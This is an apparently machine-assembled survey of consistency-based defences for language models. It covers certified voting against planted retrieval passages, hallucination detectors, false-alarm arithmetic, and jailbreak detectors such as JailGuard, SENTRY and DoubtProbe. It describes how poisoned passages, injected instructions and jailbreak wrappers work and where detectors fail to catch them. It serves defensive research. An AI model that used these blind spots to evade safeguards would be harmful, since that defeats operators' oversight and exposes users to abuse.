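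For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote across the passages it fetches. Suppose it fetches ten, one of which an attacker planted. If the nine genuine passages give the right answer five votes and the runner-up three, the planted passage can only make it five to four. In general, the result is safe if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. A lead of one would not be enough here, because the attacker could force a tie.

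To count votes over free-text answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone. One planted passage can raise any keyword's count by only one. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues find every set of keywords that the attacker could make survive, generate the answer for each set, and take the worst answer.

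With one planted passage in ten, they certified 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions. On short-answer questions about current events, the Mistral 7B model with the keyword method got 71 percent right without an attack, compared with 69 percent for the undefended system. The certified figure was 38 percent, meaning that for 38 of the 100 test questions, no single planted passage can produce a wrong answer, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The other questions lack this proof but are not necessarily vulnerable. Under two actual attacks, the defended system got 72 percent right, while the undefended one fell to 5 and 16 percent. The certified figure declines as the attacker plants more passages and reaches zero at five out of ten.

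Reducing answers to keywords lowers their quality more when the answers are long. When Mistral wrote short biographies, its score from a judge model fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. A version that combines the model's next-token probabilities across passages scored 71.2. RobustRAG was also 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, since a model that sees one passage at a time cannot combine facts from several.

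*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes Xiang and Wu, reports larger accuracy losses from RobustRAG with other models and test sets. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 on biographies with ordinary RAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG. ReliabilityRAG also starts with a separate answer from each passage, but an entailment model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaks ties in favor of passages with a higher search rank, and gives the model the full text of the passages it keeps. With this method, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.1 on biographies without an attack. When instructions were injected into the top-ranked passage, it scored 77.9, compared with 60.4 for RobustRAG.

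The theorem for this method lets the attacker control up to a fifth of the passages. If the entailment model makes few enough errors, the chance that a planted passage gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. If the entailment model never erred, the method would withstand any minority of planted passages. But with m genuine passages, the rate of false contradictions between genuine answers has to stay below 1/(2m), which is about 6 percent for eight passages and 1.25 percent for forty. A real entailment model has a roughly fixed error rate, so adding passages makes this condition harder to meet, yet the theorem only applies when there are many passages.

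The entailment model must also detect most contradictions between genuine and planted answers, and an attacker can write a passage that makes this difficult. The model that Shen and colleagues used scored about 91 percent on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately hard one. They argue that any worthwhile attack must contradict the genuine passages, because its purpose is to change the answer. This argument is convincing for a passage that gives a false date, but less so for one that adds a product to a list of recommendations. RobustRAG's proof doesn't depend on detecting contradictions, because it only counts how many answers a planted passage can affect.

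## Measurements with no attacker: honest errors and false alarms

Much of the research measuring consistency checks involves no attacker. These results still matter for security because nearly all queries a deployed check examines will be harmless.

### From voting to error detection

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model works through a problem several times with random sampling, and the user keeps the most common final answer. Correct lines of reasoning usually reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. The share of attempts that give the most common answer can also serve as a measure of confidence.

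Counting votes is harder when the answer is a paragraph, so Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, scored one sentence at a time. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then checked all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in about 73 percent. For each passage, the detector draws 20 more versions from the same prompt and asks a language model whether each version supports a given sentence. The sentence's score is the share of versions judged not to support it. A high score means GPT-3 probably made the sentence up.

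Manakul and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged sentences that are wrong across different thresholds. Random scores would get 73 out of 100, because 73 percent of the sentences were wrong. The best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities got 87.5, and SelfCheckGPT got 93.4. Comparing each passage with the opening of the real Wikipedia article, instead of with GPT-3's other versions, raised the judge's correlation with human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.86.

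Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, first groups the sampled answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

H = −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers that all mean the same have an entropy of zero, and ten that all differ have the maximum, about 2.30. (A more elaborate version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.) The entropy is 0.90 whether the correct answer is in the group of six or the group of one, and it is zero for ten copies of the same mistake.

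### Why SAC3 added paraphrases and a second model

Zhang and colleagues designed SAC3 to detect mistakes that a model repeats when resampled. Paraphrasing the question can expose errors that depend on its wording, as with 3691, and asking a second model can expose errors that the first makes however the question is worded.

SAC3 has the model write ten paraphrases of the question, discards any that fail a check for equivalent meaning, and puts the rest to that model and a second one. The final score is the disagreement across paraphrases plus the disagreement with the second model multiplied by an adjustable weight.

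On questions about prime numbers, resampling alone had an AUROC of 0.659 and paraphrasing had 0.994. However, this test was unusually easy for paraphrasing. Every number in it was prime, so the correct answer was always "yes", and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. A model that answers "yes" to most paraphrases will contradict nearly all of the wrong answers.

The results on open-ended questions are more informative because the wrong answers came from a model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, resampling scored 0.742, paraphrasing scored 0.813, and a version that puts the paraphrases to a second model scored 0.880. On questions taken from real web searches, paraphrasing raised the score from 0.705 to 0.772, but using the second model's answers instead gave only 0.727. A second model helps only if it can answer the question, and both of the second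 models that Zhang and colleagues tried often declined to answer when asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* describes a different way to vary the query. Its measure, Cross-Contextual Consistency (not the sandbagging detector C³), leaves the question intact and puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of it. A problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace might begin with a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle. The check collects 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, then measures how far the two sets differ. Wu, Jiang and Aragam compared this with resampling and paraphrasing on six benchmarks, averaging over 16 models:

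| Benchmark | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| School statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Programming | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

The figures are AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Added context does best on every benchmark, though the gain over resampling is mostly small. Paraphrasing does slightly worse than resampling on every benchmark, which conflicts with the SAC3 results. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model writing the paraphrases sometimes changes the meaning. SAC3 filters out such paraphrases, which may explain part of the difference.

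### Errors that repeat in every sample

All these methods assume that correct answers resemble one another more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into testable statements. The most useful one for a detector is that a correct answer is more similar than an incorrect one to the other answers to the same question. They drew 30 answers per question on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarising and writing database queries. The statement held on average for all eight.

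The pattern was much less dependable for single questions. Xiao and colleagues tested one set of real search queries in groups, and they needed five or six questions per group before the pattern reached statistical significance in 60 percent of the groups, whereas a detector has to judge one question at a time. The pattern was also weaker for a model fine-tuned to write database queries than for one that had only seen a few examples, perhaps because fine-tuning makes wrong answers less varied. But these were two different models, so something else may explain the gap.

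*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition, since errors that never vary have an entropy near zero. The AUROC can fall below chance because some correct answers vary and so have higher entropy than these errors.

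Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is resampled, in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. So as models improve, resampling may catch a smaller share of their remaining mistakes.

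*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes a similar failure in models trained to follow instructions. In one class of errors, more than 68 percent persisted across ten resamplings. For answers that the models gave at least 95 percent probability, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. This test, too, selects the cases where resampling has the most difficulty detecting errors, but they are the cases where a user has least reason to suspect one.

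A highly consistent model may not be safer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether their own output had it. In one example, Gemini 2.5 listed several attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, then denied that the line had all of them. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

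The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. On the fitted curve, an increase in consistency from 0.5 to 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, corresponds to about 40 percent higher odds of a mistake. But this pattern comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about that concept.

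This may be because some models approve of almost anything they have written, which would make them look consistent and also let mistakes through. The association weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one test of whether a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. They acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. The result is therefore a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it provides little evidence about whether a contradiction in a particular answer is a warning sign.

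### Asking a different model

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They used this to improve a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A second model reads the first one's answer, and the detector combines signals from both. On self-consistent errors about a subject outside the detector's training data, AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

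*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares only the text of the answers. It measures how much a model's answers differ from one another and how much they differ from other models' answers. The second figure is the total uncertainty, and the gap between the two is the part that resampling misses.

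Suppose a model always wrongly gives 1998 as a company's founding year. Its answers never differ, so its own uncertainty is zero. If two of four other models always give 1989 and the other two always give 1998, the first model disagrees with half of them. Counting a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1, the total uncertainty is 0.5. If all four also gave 1998, the total uncertainty would be zero and the error would go undetected.

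Hamidieh and colleagues tested both approaches with ten answers each, either all from one model or two from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Using five models improved the average AUROC on all ten tasks, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on translation from German. The method also raised AUROC for larger commercial models on short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

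The gains were smaller on tasks with many acceptable answers, where models can disagree without any of them being wrong. The method also works less well if the models share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. It can only detect an attack that does not affect the second model in the same way, a condition these tests did not examine. If both models read the same doctored document, they may both repeat what it says.

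The second model doesn't have to answer the question. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable a second model finds the first model's answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this measure was a better signal of correctness than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

### How the detectors rank

Comparing published results is difficult because researchers use different models, questions and numbers of samples. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets. They drew five samples per question for every method that needs them. These are the average AUROCs on question answering for some of the detectors:

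| Detector | What it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Contradictions between samples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
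| Lexical similarity | Shared words between samples | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings between samples | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

On all four models, the probabilities of a single answer predicted errors better than any of the three sampling methods in the table. Semantic entropy scored well below the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues found with other models and questions. Five samples give a coarse estimate of entropy, since they allow only seven combinations of group sizes.

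The ranking of the methods changes with the task. On mathematics, lexical similarity reached 0.82 for Qwen3 14B, ahead of the trained classifier's 0.77. On questions that require calling software tools, the classifier reached 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B, while semantic entropy reached 0.60. Sampling is therefore a reasonable choice when an operator can see only a model's text, but there is little reason to prefer it when probabilities or activations are available. The classifier does need labelled training examples, unlike sampling methods.

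### Disagreement without manipulation

Very capable systems also contradict themselves when nobody has attacked them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records rose and fell over time, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

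In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change their answers to an identical question. They asked several models each question from a corrected version of MMLU ten times, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same choice at least nine times. At a low temperature of 0.3, most of the small models (up to 8 billion parameters) were consistent on 52 to 79 percent of the questions, and the three medium-sized models (50 to 80 billion) on 96 to 99 percent.

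These results show how a simple alarm would behave. Suppose it fires whenever fewer than nine of ten answers match, and suppose the system returns the most common answer. The percentages below follow from the published counts, which are rounded:

| Model | Temperature | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 11% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 33% | 81% |
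| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 1% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 3% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 7% | 41% |

On the small model, raising the temperature doubles the number of errors caught but triples the false alarms. The larger models cause few false alarms, but they repeat most of their errors, so the check misses them. An operator therefore can't reuse a threshold set for one model or temperature on another. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that the larger models may have seen some of the questions in training, which would make them look more consistent than they are on new questions.

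The comparison step also adds noise. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times with identical prompts and settings, an average of 92 percent of the runs agreed with the most common verdict. A judge that departs from its most common verdict in 8 percent of runs can mark matching answers as contradictory.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose that one query in 1,000 is an attack, and that a check detects 90 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 5 percent. Out of 100,000 queries, 100 are attacks and the check catches 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

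90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent. At the current rate, under 2 percent of alarms would be real even if the check caught every attack.

Running a second check on the flagged queries helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's. Two independent checks of this quality would both flag 81 attacks and about 250 harmless queries, so about a quarter of the queries flagged twice would be attacks. But a question that gets inconsistent answers in the first check because it is ambiguous will probably get them in the second too.

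Five thousand false alarms may be acceptable if each one only sends a query to a slower automatic check, but probably not if each one blocks the user or calls a human reviewer.

### Fixing the false positive rate with harmless paraphrases

A permutation test can set a limit on false alarms without anyone knowing in advance how noisy the model is. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a document changes a model's answer to a question. The test has four steps:

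1. Write ten harmless paraphrases of the question. Assign five at random to be asked with the document and five to be asked without it.
2. Measure the average distance between the two groups of answers.
3. Divide the same ten answers into two groups of five in every other possible way, and measure the distance each time.
4. Raise an alarm if the real division has one of the six largest distances.

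There are 126 ways to divide ten answers into two groups of five. If the document has no effect, the real division is no more likely than any other to rank in the top six. The false positive rate is then at most 6/126, or 4.8 percent, if ties count against raising an alarm. The paraphrases supply the ordinary variation, so a model sensitive to wording has larger distances in all the divisions, not just the real one.

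A stricter limit on false alarms requires more queries. Seven answers in each group allow 1,716 divisions, and raising an alarm only when the actual division ranks first brings the false-alarm rate below 0.06 percent. That would satisfy the base-rate calculation above, but such a strict test will miss more attacks, and the procedure doesn't estimate how many. The guarantee also covers only documents that have no effect on the answers. A genuine company profile that corrects a model's wrong founding date changes the answers just as a doctored one would, so it can also trigger an alarm.

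### What repeated queries cost

Each method multiplies the work of answering a question:

- SelfCheckGPT draws 20 extra passages. With about eight sentences per passage, its best version then makes 160 further calls to a judge model.
- In its default configuration, SAC3 collects 21 extra answers, 11 of them from the second model, and compares each with the original. It also makes calls to write and check the paraphrases.
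- Cross-Contextual Consistency uses 60 answers per question, as well as calls to decide which answers are equivalent.

Using fewer samples or paraphrases often works nearly as well. Manakul and colleagues found that cutting SelfCheckGPT from 20 samples to four lowered its correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues saw little improvement in SAC3 beyond five paraphrases and suggest using two to four. Running the calls in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation.

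At least one widely available product, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, resamples answers in this way. It is an open-source toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, and one of its checks is a variation on SelfCheckGPT. By default, this check draws two extra responses and uses a language model to judge whether they agree with the original. Developers can have it block the reply or show the user a warning. NVIDIA's documentation presents it as protection against false claims when there are no source documents to check them against, and the toolkit has separate checks for jailbreaks.

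Drawing only two extra samples saves compute but catches mainly unstable errors. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 90 percent of the time, both extra responses will repeat it 81 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a wrong answer it gives half the time.

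## Experiments on jailbreaks

Most consistency checks for jailbreaks look for a change between refusing a request and carrying it out, whereas checks for factual errors look for claims that change from one sample to the next. The jailbreak checks rest on the hypothesis that a jailbreak creates a conflict between safety training, which pushes the model to refuse the harmful request, and instruction-following training, which pushes it to go along with the role, story or format around the request. If the two are nearly balanced, a new random sample or a small change to the prompt can change the outcome, and a batch of answers will contain both refusals and compliance.

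### Which prompts split the answers

Suppose the model refuses each altered copy of a prompt with probability r, independently of the other copies. The chance that eight copies produce at least one refusal and at least one compliant answer is

1 − r⁸ − (1 − r)⁸

If a jailbreak succeeds with probability r on each attempt, the chance that eight independent samples split between refusal and compliance is 1 − r^8 − (1 − r)^8. This is 99 percent when r is 0.5, 57 percent when r is 0.1, and 8 percent when r is 0.01. The formula is symmetric, so a jailbreak that nearly always works is as hard to detect as one that nearly always fails. A split indicates that the prompt is near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

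Harmless prompts can lie near that boundary too. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes measures of how often a model contradicts itself over near-identical safe prompts, and argues that the usual tests of defences overlook this problem. Altering a prompt can also make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request, as random typos may have done with Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues predict that if noise does change refusals of borderline requests into compliance, heavier noise should make such models comply even more.

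### JailGuard: altering the whole prompt

JailGuard flags a prompt when the responses to its altered copies diverge. Zhang and colleagues gave it 18 ways to alter an input, eight for text and ten for images, such as rotation and blurring. Two of the text methods target the parts of a prompt most likely to belong to an attack. They count how often each word occurs, pick the three sentences with the most high-frequency words, and alter those sentences five times as heavily as the rest. The researchers reason that role-play jailbreaks keep repeating the character's name and rules, which ordinary questions rarely do. By default, JailGuard makes eight copies, about half with one of these targeted methods and the rest by inserting punctuation or by round-trip translation.

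The text test of JailGuard used 6,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 attacks that had worked on GPT-3.5, half of them jailbreaks and half injected instructions. Two researchers checked the jailbreaks by hand. Only two of the 300 prompts from one attack method were kept. JailGuard caught 86 percent of the attacks and flagged 14 percent of the harmless prompts. On images sent to MiniGPT-4, it caught 88 percent of the attacks and flagged about 21 percent of the harmless inputs.

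Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70 percent of the dataset, then reported scores on all of it, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

Much of JailGuard's advantage comes from comparing responses instead of searching them for refusals. When the researchers kept its altered copies of each input but took a majority vote based on refusal phrases, as SmoothLLM does, the share of attacks caught fell to 42 percent. A failed injection usually produces an ordinary answer to the user's question, so a search for refusal phrases finds nothing. JailGuard also needs only one response to differ from the others, whereas a majority vote needs many.

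The same sensitivity causes false alarms. A request to suggest names for a chat group gets different names every time, and JailGuard flags it. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer to most of the altered copies of a question about which pole Antarctica is at, but one long-winded reply raised the divergence to 0.11, over five times the threshold. Each extra copy is another chance for this to happen. As the number of copies rose from two to 32, the share of attacks caught rose from 66 to 100 percent, but overall accuracy peaked between six and 14 copies and then fell. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1 percent of the default detector's alarms would be for actual attacks.

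The choice of alteration also matters. Random character changes did worst on long role-play templates, which fits the evidence from Pratap and colleagues that a story still works with a few typos. Translation caught 90 percent of the template attacks, but it also flagged 21 percent of harmless prompts because it sometimes changed their meaning. Some attacks escaped every method. One asked for a story about a character who smuggles goods, and GPT-3.5 responded to it much as it would to any other request for fiction, so altering the prompt did not produce a refusal.

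### Telling a refusal from an answer

To compare responses, JailGuard turns each one into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" share nearly all their words, so this kind of comparison may rate them as alike. Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *NegBLEURT Forest*, using 161 harmful prompts they labelled by hand. They added noise at six levels, from 1 to 25 percent, and measured how similar the resulting responses were. Similarity between embeddings barely separated successful attacks from failed ones. Scores from NegBLEURT, a negation-sensitive model for comparing two texts, separated them better, but the two groups still overlapped at higher noise levels.

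The detector built from this finding examines a single response instead of comparing altered copies with one another. It extracts the sentence that most resembles a refusal or an apology and compares it with about 50 stock refusals. To do this, an algorithm called Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the collection at random, which isolates an unusual item after fewer splits than a typical one. If the new response stands out from the refusals in this way, the detector reports a successful jailbreak.

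The detector caught every successful attack on Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The published accuracies imply that it also flagged about a fifth of the failed attacks on Llama 2 and a sixth of those on Gemma 2. On prompts with 25 percent noise, it caught between 75 and 95 percent of successful attacks.

Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the experiment didn't measure the false positive rate for ordinary use. That rate would probably be very high, because answers to harmless requests don't resemble refusals either. The method makes sense only for checking whether the model complied with a request that something else has already identified as harmful.

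### Keeping the wrapper and changing the request

Many jailbreaks are reusable: a user finds a wrapper online and inserts a request. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, built a monitor that exploits this. It leaves the wrapper alone and replaces the request inside it:

1. A moderation tool from OpenAI checks the model's reply. If the reply is harmless, the monitor drops the case.
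2. A language model separates the wrapper from the request.
3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model, Mistral 7B.
4. It counts the kinds of harm in the ten replies and raises an alarm at five or more.

Consistent compliance is suspicious here. The researchers chose ten requests that Mistral reliably refuses on their own, so if it answers them inside the wrapper, the wrapper is probably responsible. They count kinds of harm as well as harmful replies because, with some long prompts, the model ignores the new request and keeps answering the old one. All ten replies may then be harmful in the same way.

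The test set contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the monitor caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply and 81.5 percent of all attempts. The second figure is lower by design, because the first step discards attacks that did not work. The jailbreaks are less varied than one would expect from their number, because 3,000 of them were made by putting different requests into the same 76 wrappers.

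Piet and colleagues also tested an ordinary classifier that reads the prompt, retraining it every week on its own labels. It did better than the monitor on this set, catching 99.8 percent at the same false positive rate. The monitor was far better on attacks unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Among prompts that drew harmful replies, the monitor caught 79 percent of those from GCG, which appends apparent nonsense, and the classifier caught 14 percent. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

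The monitor misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because the wrapper doesn't work with other requests. It can also raise a false alarm over a harmful request with no jailbreak, if Mistral answers such requests anyway.

JailGuard alters the wrapper and relies on fragile attacks breaking, whereas this monitor preserves the wrapper and relies on strong attacks continuing to work. The two theories are compatible. A jailbreak that almost never fails would escape JailGuard but be easy for the monitor to detect.

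### Hesitation within a single answer

If a jailbreak leaves a model torn between two responses, its word probabilities might show this without any repeated queries. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, describe a detector called SENTRY that tests this idea. It has the model write ten tokens with random sampling switched off, and passes over replies that contain a refusal phrase. For the rest it computes

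score = Σᵢ wᵢ · (−ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. The weight wᵢ reflects how much the meaning changes when that token is deleted, and the weights sum to one. SENTRY is not strictly a consistency check, since it uses one query, but it looks for the same supposed conflict.

With Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful ones, which the model refused, and 0.44 for jailbreaks. These scores correspond to average probabilities of about 86, 89 and 64 percent for the tokens the model chose. Rubenbauer and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that a quarter of harmless prompts exceed it. This requires no examples of attacks, but if one prompt in 1,000 were a successful jailbreak, there would be about 250 false alarms for each jailbreak caught.

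At that setting, SENTRY caught 94 to 100 percent of the successful jailbreaks on four Llama models, 77 percent on Mistral, 68 percent on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and 33 percent on Vicuna. It beat the safety classifier Llama Guard on most models, but Llama Guard also received only the first ten tokens, and the researchers note that it needs much more text.

A bigger difficulty is that the jailbreaks had a distinctive form. Most of the models received one fixed set of wrappers, which inserted random words or asked for a persona. These could make the opening of a reply less predictable whatever the request. The results for the DeepSeek-trained model suggest this, since the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of its jailbreak scores were all 0.81, as if the wrapper had repeatedly produced the same opening words. A test with harmless requests in the same wrappers would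 show whether SENTRY detects a conflict over safety or just an odd format. A second test used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the detector's performance on Llama 3 8B hardly changed, so alarming subject matter alone doesn't explain the scores.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measures the trend in a model's uncertainty at a single layer, about 69 percent of the way through the network in the main results. The trend separated harmful prompts from two large sets of harmless ones in three models. The separation was much weaker for a harder set of harmless prompts from the JailbreakBench collection, so a high score on easy comparisons may not carry over to a real service.

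### When the model refuses every time

Refusals are often more uniform than ordinary answers. In the SENTRY experiment, Llama 2's refusals of plainly harmful requests typically scored 0.01, compared with 0.14 for its answers to harmless ones. A detector that flags variation will therefore rate such refusals as the safest responses.

Nearly identical refusals explain most of the misses in "The Consistency Confound", the AI-written study of semantic entropy that Trehan and Chopra describe. The detector missed 85 to 98 percent of harmful prompts, but 73 to 97 percent of those missed prompts had drawn such refusals, so they were failed jailbreaks.

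It is much less clear how well the detector did on prompts that did not produce uniform refusals. If it missed 85 of 100 prompts and 97 percent of those were uniform refusals, it caught 15 of about 18 other prompts. If it missed 98 and only 73 percent of those were uniform refusals, it caught two of about 28. The two published ranges are therefore compatible with a detector that catches most of these other prompts and with one that catches hardly any. Some of these prompts may also have been unsuccessful attacks. The result is strong evidence against using this detector to find jailbreak attempts, but it is only weak evidence about how well the detector finds successful jailbreaks.

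Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95 percent of the experimental design, execution and writing, and between half and 95 percent of the work on the hypothesis. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code and the text. According to the checklist submitted with the study, humans contributed only a final check and light copy-editing to the writing. But Trehan and Chopra also describe two rounds of editing alongside the AI, one to tone down overoptimistic claims.

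The study appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human expert assessed it, and three of the four, including the human, gave it a borderline acceptance. One AI reviewer objected that the entropy measure differed from the standard version and that the study used a narrow range of embedding and sampling settings. The human thought most of the baselines were too simple and wanted comparisons with stronger defences. Another AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses. The code passed the organisers' audit, so the main doubt is how far the result extends to other versions of semantic entropy.

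JailGuard avoids the problem with a separate rule that flags unanimous refusals. The rule lets JailGuard detect failed attacks too, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only on successful ones. But it will also flag any harmless question that the model always refuses.

### Rebuilding the request from a summary

*DoubtProbe* describes a check on the request instead of the answers, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. One prompted language model breaks the request into a structured summary, another rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and a third compares the rebuilt request with the original. A jailbreak may scatter its harmful content through pieces of code that make sense only when assembled. If the summary records little more than a programming task, the rebuilt request lacks the harmful content, and this mismatch is the warning sign. The check can therefore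 work even when the first model misses the attack. A separate step checks the original request for harmful intent, and the system blocks the request if either check flags it.

The researchers tested each part alone on Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | No defence | Rebuilding only | Direct judgement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts | 42.8 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 24.9 |
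| PAIR (persuasive plain English) | 45.1 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Requests hidden in code or ciphers | 15.2 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Average over nine tests | 23.7 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The comparison works very well on requests hidden in code but has almost no effect on role-play jailbreaks, which state their harmful content openly. On PAIR, the direct judgement alone performs as well as the full system.

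In the role-play row, rebuilding alone lowered the attack success rate by only about half a percentage point, so adding it to the direct judgement should have lowered the rate from 32.6 percent to about 32, but the rate fell to 24.9. Something else, such as variation between runs, must account for most of that drop. The nine-test average also needs some care, because five of the tests had success rates of 8 percent or less without any defence.

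The full system refused 2.2 percent of ordinary harmless requests and 1.6 percent of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. With Llama 3.1 70B in place of Qwen, these rates were 6.8 and 2.3 percent. The system added only about 5 percent to the response time because the checks run while the model writes its answer. The false positive rates are lower than JailGuard's, but much of the difference comes from a judge that just reads the prompt, which is not a consistency check.

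### Training models to ignore the wrapper

Consistency can also be a training goal. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond to a request wrapped in jailbreak text as they would to the bare request. One version trains the model to give the wrapped request the same answer it gave the bare one, which is typically a refusal if the request is harmful. Another trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped request to match those on the bare one. Because the targets come from the current model, nobody has to write ideal answers that may go out of date.

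Training on answers cut the jailbreak success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on one set of harmful requests. Matching activations also lowered the rate, but by less.

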